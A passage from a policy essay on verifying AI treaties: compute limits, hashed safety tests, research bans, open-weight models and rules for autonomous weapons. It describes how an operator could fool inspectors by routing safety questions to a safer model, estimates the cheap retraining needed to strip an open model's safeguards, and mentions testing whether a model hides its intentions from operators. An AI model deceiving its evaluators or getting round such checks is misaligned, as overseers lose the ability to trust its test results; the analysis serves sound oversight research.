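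The restriction stops groups of chips from training efficiently together, but each group can still train on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, and would reach the stricter 10²³ limit on post-training in 23 days. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges between distant chips. Slow links would therefore work best alongside other checks or with smaller groups.

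### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could in theory replace much of this equipment. The operator's computer would produce a mathematical certificate that it had carried out a stated calculation correctly, and the inspectors could check the certificate without seeing the model or trusting the chip.

The obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds for a single query to a model with billions of parameters. An H100 can do one pass through a model of a billion parameters in a few milliseconds, so producing the proof could take tens of thousands of times as long as the computation it verifies. A developer that already needs thousands of chips for months couldn't absorb that overhead. *OVIG* also describes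 current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a way to check inference that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The operator commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, then reveals a few entries along randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the question. The assurance is weaker because it relies on sampling and on the observation that different models produce measurably different records.

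Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation that the operator chose to prove. It can't show that other chips were idle, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chip hours. Signed logs from secure chips could cover every job at much lower cost, provided that the chips were trustworthy. With network taps, inspectors would have to trust a simpler device instead, but they would get less information. Interviews are the cheapest method and may reveal why someone ran a job, which no machine can, but an engineer's memory won't establish whether a run stopped at 9 × 10²³ FLOP or went over the cap. A regime that had to start next year would probably rely on interviews and inspectors, then add taps and sensors as they were shown to work.

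### Matching a safety test to the model in use

Some agreements might allow a model only after it passes a safety test. Inspectors would then need to know that the operator hadn't tested a harmless model and released a different one.

Hashes can show whether a deployed model is the one that was tested. The operator loads its model into a secure enclave, which calculates a hash of the weights and code and runs a test program that both sides have approved. The enclave then releases the score and the hash together under one signature. Later, the chips that serve customers report the hash of the model they are running. If the hashes match, the chips are running the tested model. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the operator would need a new test.

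If the inspectors don't trust the reports from the operator's chips, they can take a random sample of real questions and answers and rerun the questions on the tested model in a trusted cluster. When inference is exactly repeatable, a different answer indicates that the operator used a different model or changed the settings. But a dishonest operator might write code that sends safety-related questions to a safer model and everything else to the dangerous one, so the inspectors would have to check the code around the model as well as the weights.

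This check requires someone to store users' questions, which may be medical, commercial or secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators keep the questions for only a few days, store them in the user's own country, or save only a small sample, which inspectors would choose from hashes of the questions. Storage would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so the main objection is privacy.

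The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried part of this process in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot ran confidential safety evaluations on chips with secure enclaves. It involved willing partners, however, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break the current enclaves. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so inspectors might be certain which model passed a test without knowing whether that model is safe.

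### Transparency and exposure to attack

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the need for monitoring is what usually prevents arms control. A state won't accept limits unless it can see enough to know that its rival is keeping to them. But the access that reveals cheating may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in an attack. If any inspection good enough to verify the deal would make the inspected state too vulnerable, the two sides can't agree, even when both would prefer limits to an arms race.

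AI makes one part of this conflict worse because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas seeing a missile does not give an inspector the missile. Hashes and trusted clusters deal with this problem quite well. Three hundred pass-or-fail results amount to 300 bits of information, while the weights of a leading model take up trillions of bits. If the equipment works as designed, inspectors could verify a training run and learn almost nothing about how to repeat it.

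They would still learn where the data centres are and how much computing each contains, which is what a military planner would want to know. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the danger. That is a fair precedent, though a government that runs much of its defence on a few large data centres may be less comfortable disclosing this information. Power readings could also reveal more than the operator intended, for example if military use of a model surged before an operation. The host also has to search every tap or sensor for hidden functions, because each is a foreign-approved device inside a sensitive building.

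The crudest methods reveal the least about what chips are used for. Slow connections limit what a group of chips can do, and no one has to read the code running on them, so a state could use chips limited in this way for classified inference. Where checks leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a fallback, switching the chips off and continuing to verify that they stay off. This reveals nothing about the owner's work, but the owner can't use the chips. States could accept detailed checks on commercial data centres and tighter physical limits on military ones.

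Timing is a bigger difficulty. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend on more intrusive inspections, when the parties had little experience of trusting each other.

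## Restricting research, algorithms and published models

Limits on hardware work only while a dangerous system needs a lot of hardware. Better training methods can reduce that amount, and they spread easily because they consist of ideas and code. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, so a treaty that restricted only one would let developers advance through the other. They would therefore restrict research too, though they admit this is normally a bad idea.

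Gradual progress in algorithms would give inspectors some warning, but a sudden jump might not. A shift away from deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's leading models, might not either. If another approach needed few chips, chip registers and data-centre inspections would miss it, though nobody has shown that such an approach exists. Scher and colleagues cite the fact that people learn from far less data than current models do as evidence that large savings remain possible. This suggests that more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers are close to achieving it.

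### What the MIRI agreement would restrict

The draft's restrictions cover research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute needed to train it. They also cover methods of spreading training over many sites to avoid monitoring, new ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs, since more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or a robot built for one task, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

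A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify restricted work as banned or controlled. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the division review it. The division would also answer researchers' questions about how their work would be classified. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The draft's wording is broad so that each government is responsible for its part if, for example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

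Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The United States already has some of the legal tools. Its "deemed export" rule requires a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the country. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or using their own inventions.

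Officials would identify researchers mainly by their work history. American and Chinese interviewers would question people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, and would track their jobs. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The researcher's own government could send someone to watch an interview, which might prevent mistreatment but would discourage honest answers. As a separate check, inspectors at monitored training runs would look for methods missing from the approved list, which could be a sign of banned research.

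Whistleblowers could report banned research as well as hidden chips. The draft cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, treats retaliation as a violation, and requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government running a secret project would probably ignore its promises to protect whistleblowers at home, so asylum abroad matters more. States could also pay for information, although Scher and colleagues warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country. They cite a less adversarial precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. A research ban would put many AI specialists out of work, and similar support would give them less reason to continue in secret.

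*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses much of the same text but is stricter. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or efficient, and all research into AI other than machine learning. It would also allow officials to monitor researchers' whereabouts.

### Three test cases

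Both drafts clearly restrict a method for training general-purpose models with a tenth of the compute. The definition Scher and colleagues use would probably allow a method that saves 5%, since that is hardly a "dramatic" reduction. But twenty such savings in a row would cut the compute by 64%, which is almost a year's progress at the threefold rate they assume. The stricter draft would restrict all twenty, along with a great deal of routine software engineering.

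A safety team might want to test whether a very capable model hides its intentions from its operators. The team could study existing models and modify them within the post-training limit. To train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need an exemption. The technical body may grant one for safety evaluations, but either the United States or China could veto it. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the exemption would need approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council.

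Safety research can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A ban would therefore block some safety work or let some capability work through. It would also complicate ending the halt. One possible condition for lifting the halt is years of successful research on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match human intentions. Researchers would have to do that research mostly on models weaker than the ones they were worried about.

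The third case is a mathematician who finds a better way to split large matrix calculations across thousands of chips, intending it for climate simulations. The method would also speed up AI training, which consists largely of matrix calculations. The draft by Scher and colleagues explicitly permits climate research and restricts methods "for training general-purpose AI systems". On a natural reading, it allows the mathematics but not its use in training. But once the mathematician publishes, anyone can use the method for training. The division could first ask how much the method helps AI, but answering that would require someone to do the restricted research.

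The definition works well for large, deliberate advances in AI, but much less well for general-purpose mathematics and software. In those fields, a rule based on the researcher's purpose would miss important advances, and a rule based on the effects of the research would cover much of ordinary science.

### Nuclear physics, cryptography and recombinant DNA

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged colleagues not to publish work that could lead to a bomb. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes his dilemma: few people would listen unless he explained the danger, but explaining it would spread the knowledge. A French group published its results in 1939 anyway. By 1942 American journals had stopped printing fission research, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov took their silence as a sign that the Americans were working on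 a bomb.

In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies, and Bostrom thinks it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the law violates free speech, and the law remains in force.

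Secrecy somewhat delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, and it has lasted because governments controlled most of the laboratories and there was little civilian demand for bomb designs. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, probably more because plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to make than because of secrecy. For AI, this suggests that research bans would work best as a supplement to chip controls.

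Controls on cryptography failed faster. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and software companies often sold weaker versions abroad. Programmers got around the rules by putting code on the internet or exporting it as printed books. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, online shops needed it, and critics argued in court that code was speech. The government moved commercial encryption to its dual-use list in 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2000. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, but they also weakened security long after they were lifted. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions, which attackers could break.

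AI algorithms resemble encryption more than bomb designs, since they are software with a huge civilian market. The main difference is that encryption ran on any personal computer, while training a frontier AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips.

Scientists can also restrain themselves. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier work and prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

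The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and they expected to resume soon. AI companies have far more money at stake, and MIRI's proposed halt could last decades. Asilomar also had no way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme.

### Open-weight models

No government can recall an open-weight model, so the draft by Scher and colleagues limits only the further training of those already published. The limit of 10²³ FLOP might stop someone from making an old model much more capable, but not from removing its safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Retraining a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁸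 operations, less than a twenty-thousandth of the limit. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in three hours.

A September 2026 estimate put downloadable models three to six months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. If testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments would therefore have little time before anyone could download a model with the same ability. The estimate describes general performance, so the delay for a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, could be shorter or longer. Better training methods would tend to narrow the gap by making it cheaper to catch up.

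Open weights also have benefits. The safety team in the second test case could examine an open model in detail without asking a company for access, and a small country could run it without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. A ban on all open models would remove these benefits even for models that pose little danger.

A more targeted rule would require tests before publication. Testers should first retrain the model to drop its safeguards, because some users would do the same. The tests would not catch every danger, since users may find new ways to improve a model after its release. But a mistaken release can't be reversed, unlike a mistaken decision to block one. This justifies more caution about publishing weights than about offering the same model as an online service, which the company can switch off.

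### Does controlling knowledge require mass surveillance?

Bostrom's argument covers dangerous inventions in general. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and asks how civilisation could have survived. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Continued research may uncover a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction.
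2. Some people would use it whatever the punishment. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
3. Secrecy would eventually fail, because insiders would leak the discovery or others would make it independently.
4. If the ingredients were already everywhere, governments could not remove them.
5. Governments would therefore have to stop people before they acted, which would require watching everyone in real time.
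6. A single country that refused could endanger the rest, so surveillance would have to be worldwide.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert officers, who could send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

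Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether governments should build the surveillance system. He also leaves open whether such a technology exists to be found, and warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion. Maxwell Tabarrok criticised the argument in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), but acknowledged that Bostrom was giving one reason in favour of surveillance and had not weighed everything.

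In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) replies that mass surveillance might fail to prevent one catastrophe and create another, a repressive state. He quotes Tabarrok: "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". He also asks who would fund and run the system, and doubts that the United Nations could persuade every leader to accept it. He argues that even if it did, the system couldn't cover every place where someone might do dangerous research, and rogue groups would ignore the rules. He compares the idea to American proposals in the 1990s for government access to encrypted messages.

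Thierer's strongest point is that monitors would have to assess every possible use of a scientist's research, not just watch for harmful work. This could discourage research that makes people safer, which Bostrom wants to speed up. The climate mathematician's case shows that this problem arises even under a much narrower regime.

The fourth step of the surveillance argument does not yet apply to frontier AI, because developing a leading model still takes thousands of expensive chips. Thierer cites a 2016 article to argue that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, which is true of many small projects. Scher and colleagues want a research ban partly so that leading models continue to require large numbers of chips. They would monitor thousands of specialists now to avoid having to monitor billions of people later. Bostrom also suggests targeted measures, such as background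 checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

Even a targeted regime could oppress the people it targets, and officials could expand it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they answer that a race to superintelligence could leave far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this answer much less persuasive.

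### How few researchers there are, and how large their experiments

The case for a targeted regime rests partly on the small number of people at the frontier. The first two columns below give Scher and colleagues' rough estimates. The last column assumes that each person is interviewed twice a year and that each interviewer conducts 400 interviews a year.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
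|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Perhaps 10 million | 50,000 |

Covering the first two groups looks manageable. The first probably includes only a few hundred people who are critical to frontier work. But these numbers count only the people who build today's systems. A secret project on a different approach might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues concede would be much harder to detect. New students would also keep learning skills already in textbooks.

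Supporters can also argue that inspectors at declared data centres could notice the larger experiments. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers usually test it at increasing scale. But the initial discovery may need very little compute. In 2017 Google researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The MIRI agreement's threshold for reporting a run would be more than 400 times higher. Monitoring could therefore slow the development of a new method without preventing its discovery.

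Automation would weaken the argument from small numbers first, because a project might need only a dozen trusted people if AI systems did most of the work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research. That judgement is now more than a year old, and AI systems have since taken on more research work.

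The argument from large experiments should hold for longer, because AIs doing research would still need chips to run on and more to test their ideas, though they might choose experiments better and so need fewer of them. Inspectors would also struggle to tell an AI designing a training method from one doing ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues think that checking for forbidden uses of an existing model is much harder than checking for new training, and might become impossible. A company that runs a model for its customers could at least watch for banned requests, as many already do for requests about biological weapons.

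Nobody would be monitoring an open-weight model run on private chips. Suppose such a model could do original research and used 100 billion weights for each token. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, could run about 400 copies at 20 tokens a second each, even at 10% utilisation. Running them would leave little computing capacity for experiments, but inspectors would have no staff to interview and no declared site to visit.

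## Rules for robots and autonomous weapons

Armed drones are easier to find and count than AI models on private computers. But most of the rules governments have discussed for drones concern how a drone picks its target and whether a person approves the attack, and both depend largely on software.

### What a rule can regulate

Governments could restrict the machines, for instance by banning armed drones below a certain weight or limiting how many each country owns. They could restrict autonomy by listing the steps a machine may not take without a person, such as choosing a target or firing. They could also limit targets, for instance by allowing a machine to attack missiles but never people, or confine it to a certain zone for a certain time. Finally, they could specify what a commander must know and decide before an attack.

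Area and duration matter because a commander's information goes out of date. If a weapon searches for half an hour before it strikes, a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres in that time. A road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees by the time the weapon reaches it.

Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* distinguishes structural limits on the weapons a state may develop or deploy from operational limits on targets, uses and missions. Inspectors can check some structural limits in peacetime. Operational limits apply to soldiers' conduct during a war, and outsiders usually learn whether soldiers complied only afterwards, if at all.

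Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that complete bans, which are simpler, have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, for example, maritime law required a submarine to surface and give warning before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but surfacing left its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.

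### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets on its own. This definition depends on what the weapon does, not on what it looks like. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

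States have argued over how to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute over whether to add "identify". By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, included all three functions. Adding a function narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform every function listed. The longer version may not cover a weapon that only chooses among targets a person has identified.

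The expert group agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained just before the adoption that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets the definition. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. He also said that a weapon is autonomous if the people planning an attack give it only a category of target and it decides which objects to hit, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation, because they have then chosen the targets themselves.

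A drone is not an autonomous weapon when a pilot watches its video feed, chooses the target and fires, even if the drone flies itself to the area. It would count as one if it could also pick and attack targets on its own, for instance after losing its radio link.

Missile defence systems often count as autonomous weapons. In automatic mode, a naval gun such as the American Phalanx detects an incoming missile by radar, uses its speed and course to classify it as a threat or not, and opens fire if it is. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time for a sailor to approve the shot. The definition does not depend on a weapon's purpose, so the gun is not exempt for being defensive.

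A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks their source on its own, so it is autonomous. Other models send video to an operator, who picks the target. According to the chair's explanation, such a model would still count as autonomous if its software allowed it to attack without an operator's decision, even if its operators never used that mode.

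A drone that has the camera and processor to attack on its own, but not yet the software, is harder to classify. A definition based on potential capability would cover a huge number of ordinary drones. If only installed software counts, an army could remove the software to take its drones out of the category, then reinstall it overnight.

### Bans for some weapons and limits for others

Most supporters of new rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Human Rights Watch (2021) called for a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets using sensor data. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control" and require states to keep such control over all use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that someone understands the weapon and the situation, and can intervene in time.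 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes similar but more exact rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not risk breaking the law. For example, a machine might attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

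For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon finds it. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the chair's explanation? | Treatment under the ICRC's two rules |
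|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only when its pilot fires | No | Neither rule applies |
| Naval gun in automatic mode against missiles | Yes | Permitted target |
| Loitering munition that hunts military radars | Yes | Permitted target |
| Loitering munition that hunts buses carrying troops | Yes | Forbidden target |
| Loitering munition that hunts people | Yes | Banned |

Restricting a weapon to permitted targets doesn't make every use safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The ICRC would therefore also require adequate testing, reliability and human control. The expert group's draft of July 2026 contained neither of the two ICRC rules in the table, although earlier versions had allowed only targets that are military by nature.

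### Whether existing law is enough

Russia is the clearest opponent of new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further bans, argued that these weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how humans should control them.

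Under existing law, an attacker using any weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) suggests that states could extend these reviews to AI systems that advise commanders.

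The United States takes a less absolute position than Russia, favouring national guidelines over binding international rules. Its military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the preparatory meeting, it supported more work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, including technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new legal duties and did not require constant, direct human control.

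These governments are right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. The disagreement is over how much the law leaves open. It sets no limit on how long a machine may search or how large an area it may cover, and it doesn't specify how much the operator must know about the target. Two armies could apply the same principles in good faith and reach very different answers. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Article 36 doesn't resolve these differences, because the United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, and countries that do carry out reviews rarely publish them.

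Russia's claim about reducing harm may be true of some weapons, since a more accurate missile can spare people near its target. But accuracy doesn't help if the weapon misidentifies what its sensors detect, and recognising that a soldier is surrendering is much harder than recognising a tank.

### From the first meetings to the September text

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years and set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles.

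In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Even that was difficult because, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* reports, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, which took up more than a day of the meeting and kept observers out of most of the substantive discussion.

The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, working from a draft that the chair revised along the way. Support for treaty negotiations grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. The peace group WILPF reports that the number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By September it had reached 76, including 70 CCW members, which is a majority of the CCW's membership.

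The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The report, which is not binding, contains a definition, bans on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. The chair called it a monumental result, and the United States said that the group had long been unable to agree on a definition.

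Supporters of a treaty were less pleased. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of a weapon's behaviour. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

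Dropping predictability is probably the most important of these changes. The ICRC had argued that the draft's standards for predictability and reliability gave practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander can't limit a weapon's effects without knowing roughly what it will do. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This requirement partly overlaps with the predictability standard but gives testers less to measure.

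### The November mandate

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference had to decide what to do with the September text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The proposal failed because the CCW works by consensus.

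The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Its Swiss president said the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument". According to Anews, experts have until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could still be a binding protocol to the CCW or a voluntary code.

Some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used a word that Yeni Şafak translates as "develop". A mandate to negotiate usually implies that governments intend to conclude an agreement, whereas experts can develop a text that nobody ever signs. The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, because it calls for an instrument and not only elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

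A month earlier, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported that call. The committee decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution can't oblige any state to negotiate. The figure also overstates support for a treaty, since an "instrument" need not be binding.

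The United States and China have discussed human control in their own talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The White House did publish an account of a narrower understanding in 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

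Bessent's description is broader than anything in the September text but much vaguer. For example, a general who launches a thousand drones with one press of a button is "involved" in whatever they attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agreed with the two leaders' reported view, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Neither government has published a list of those decisions for conventional weapons.

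### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve each attack. Inspectors test a random sample of an army's 10,000 drones and find that each one waits for approval. After the inspectors leave, the army could install software that skips this step on all 10,000, and the drones would look the same.

Breakout time could therefore be a few hours, whereas exceeding a limit on missiles requires building more of them, which takes months or years and often leaves visible signs. Armies also have a strong reason to remove the approval step during a war, because jamming the radio link can disable a drone that needs a person's approval.

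Battlefield evidence may not settle the question either. Video of a strike can show what the drone hit without showing whether a person chose the target. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in particular attacks.

Human approval can also be nominal. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it. If an operator approves 50 targets in five minutes, each gets six seconds on average. An inspector could confirm that the approval button works without knowing whether the operator made a real decision.

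### Limits on what inspectors can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating physical features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, payload and endurance. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, so inspectors didn't have to work out what was inside each missile.

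This would make violations easier to prove, but it would also ban piloted drones that armies use every day. Lamberth and Scharre themselves find that states resist giving up weapons of high military value. A ban would work better for weapons that few armies depend on yet. Small drones are also a poor candidate because a soldier can turn a commercial one into a weapon in a workshop.

Governments could regulate visible behaviour instead. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how uncrewed naval vessels should act near other ships. Another navy could see a violation without knowing anything about the software. Such rules could reduce the risk of accidents in peacetime. However, a software update could change the behaviour without warning, and many military uses of AI are not visible from outside.

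Limits on computing would do little to control autonomous weapons, and a treaty that stopped the training of superintelligence could leave them almost untouched. Training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a three-thousandth of the level at which the MIRI agreement would require a developer to report a training run. One H100 chip at 40% utilisation could do it in about two hours. A model that recognises military vehicles need not be much larger.

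### Logs, tests and inspections

A weapon or its control station could log the software version it ran, what its sensors detected, what the operator saw and when the operator approved the attack. Each entry could include a hash of the previous one, and an outside body could hold the latest hash, so that the army couldn't change earlier entries without detection. Investigators could ask for the log of a suspicious strike and check whether someone had approved it, and how quickly.

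However, a log is only as reliable as the equipment that creates it. An army could enter false approvals in the log or say that the enemy had destroyed it. A loitering munition destroys its onboard log when it explodes, so the control station has to keep a copy, but it can't receive the data while the link is jammed. Logs also contain military secrets, such as what a sensor can detect. Logs would be most useful to a government that wants to hold its own soldiers to the rules, and much less useful against a government that ordered the violation.

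Test records can show how often a weapon confuses one kind of object with another. The ICRC wants tests in realistic and varied conditions, because a system that performs well in an empty desert may fail in a town. As with AI models, a hash could tie the results to the version tested, so any update would require new tests. States have not agreed on this. The United States and France listed the review of modified weapons among the issues the expert group had left unresolved in September.

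Inspectors could go further and examine the software itself. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Other arms manufacturers are likely to object, since an enemy could learn from a weapon's code how to deceive it. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future techniques might verify how software behaves without revealing it, but they think inspections will remain a weak option until states find a way to deal with updates made after an inspection.

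They propose two ways to do so. Monitoring devices on the weapon could report every change to its software. This would need better technology and permanent foreign access, and a routine update just before a conflict might look like a violation. Alternatively, manufacturers could put the approval step in permanent memory or in a chip designed only for that function. To change it, an army would have to open each drone and replace a part, which would take much longer than a wireless update and might break a seal. It would also be harder to correct a dangerous mistake in the permanent code.

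The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions operate without formal inspections, which supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could cite as a precedent, but compliance with such a treaty would be harder to demonstrate. The existing treaties ban whole classes of physical objects, and a government can destroy its stock in front of witnesses. Deleting software proves little because a copy may survive elsewhere. At first, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to rely mainly on governments' self-discipline and on investigations after attacks. A complete ban on machines that target people would give investigators the clearest rule to apply, but they would still have to prove that no person had chosen the victim.

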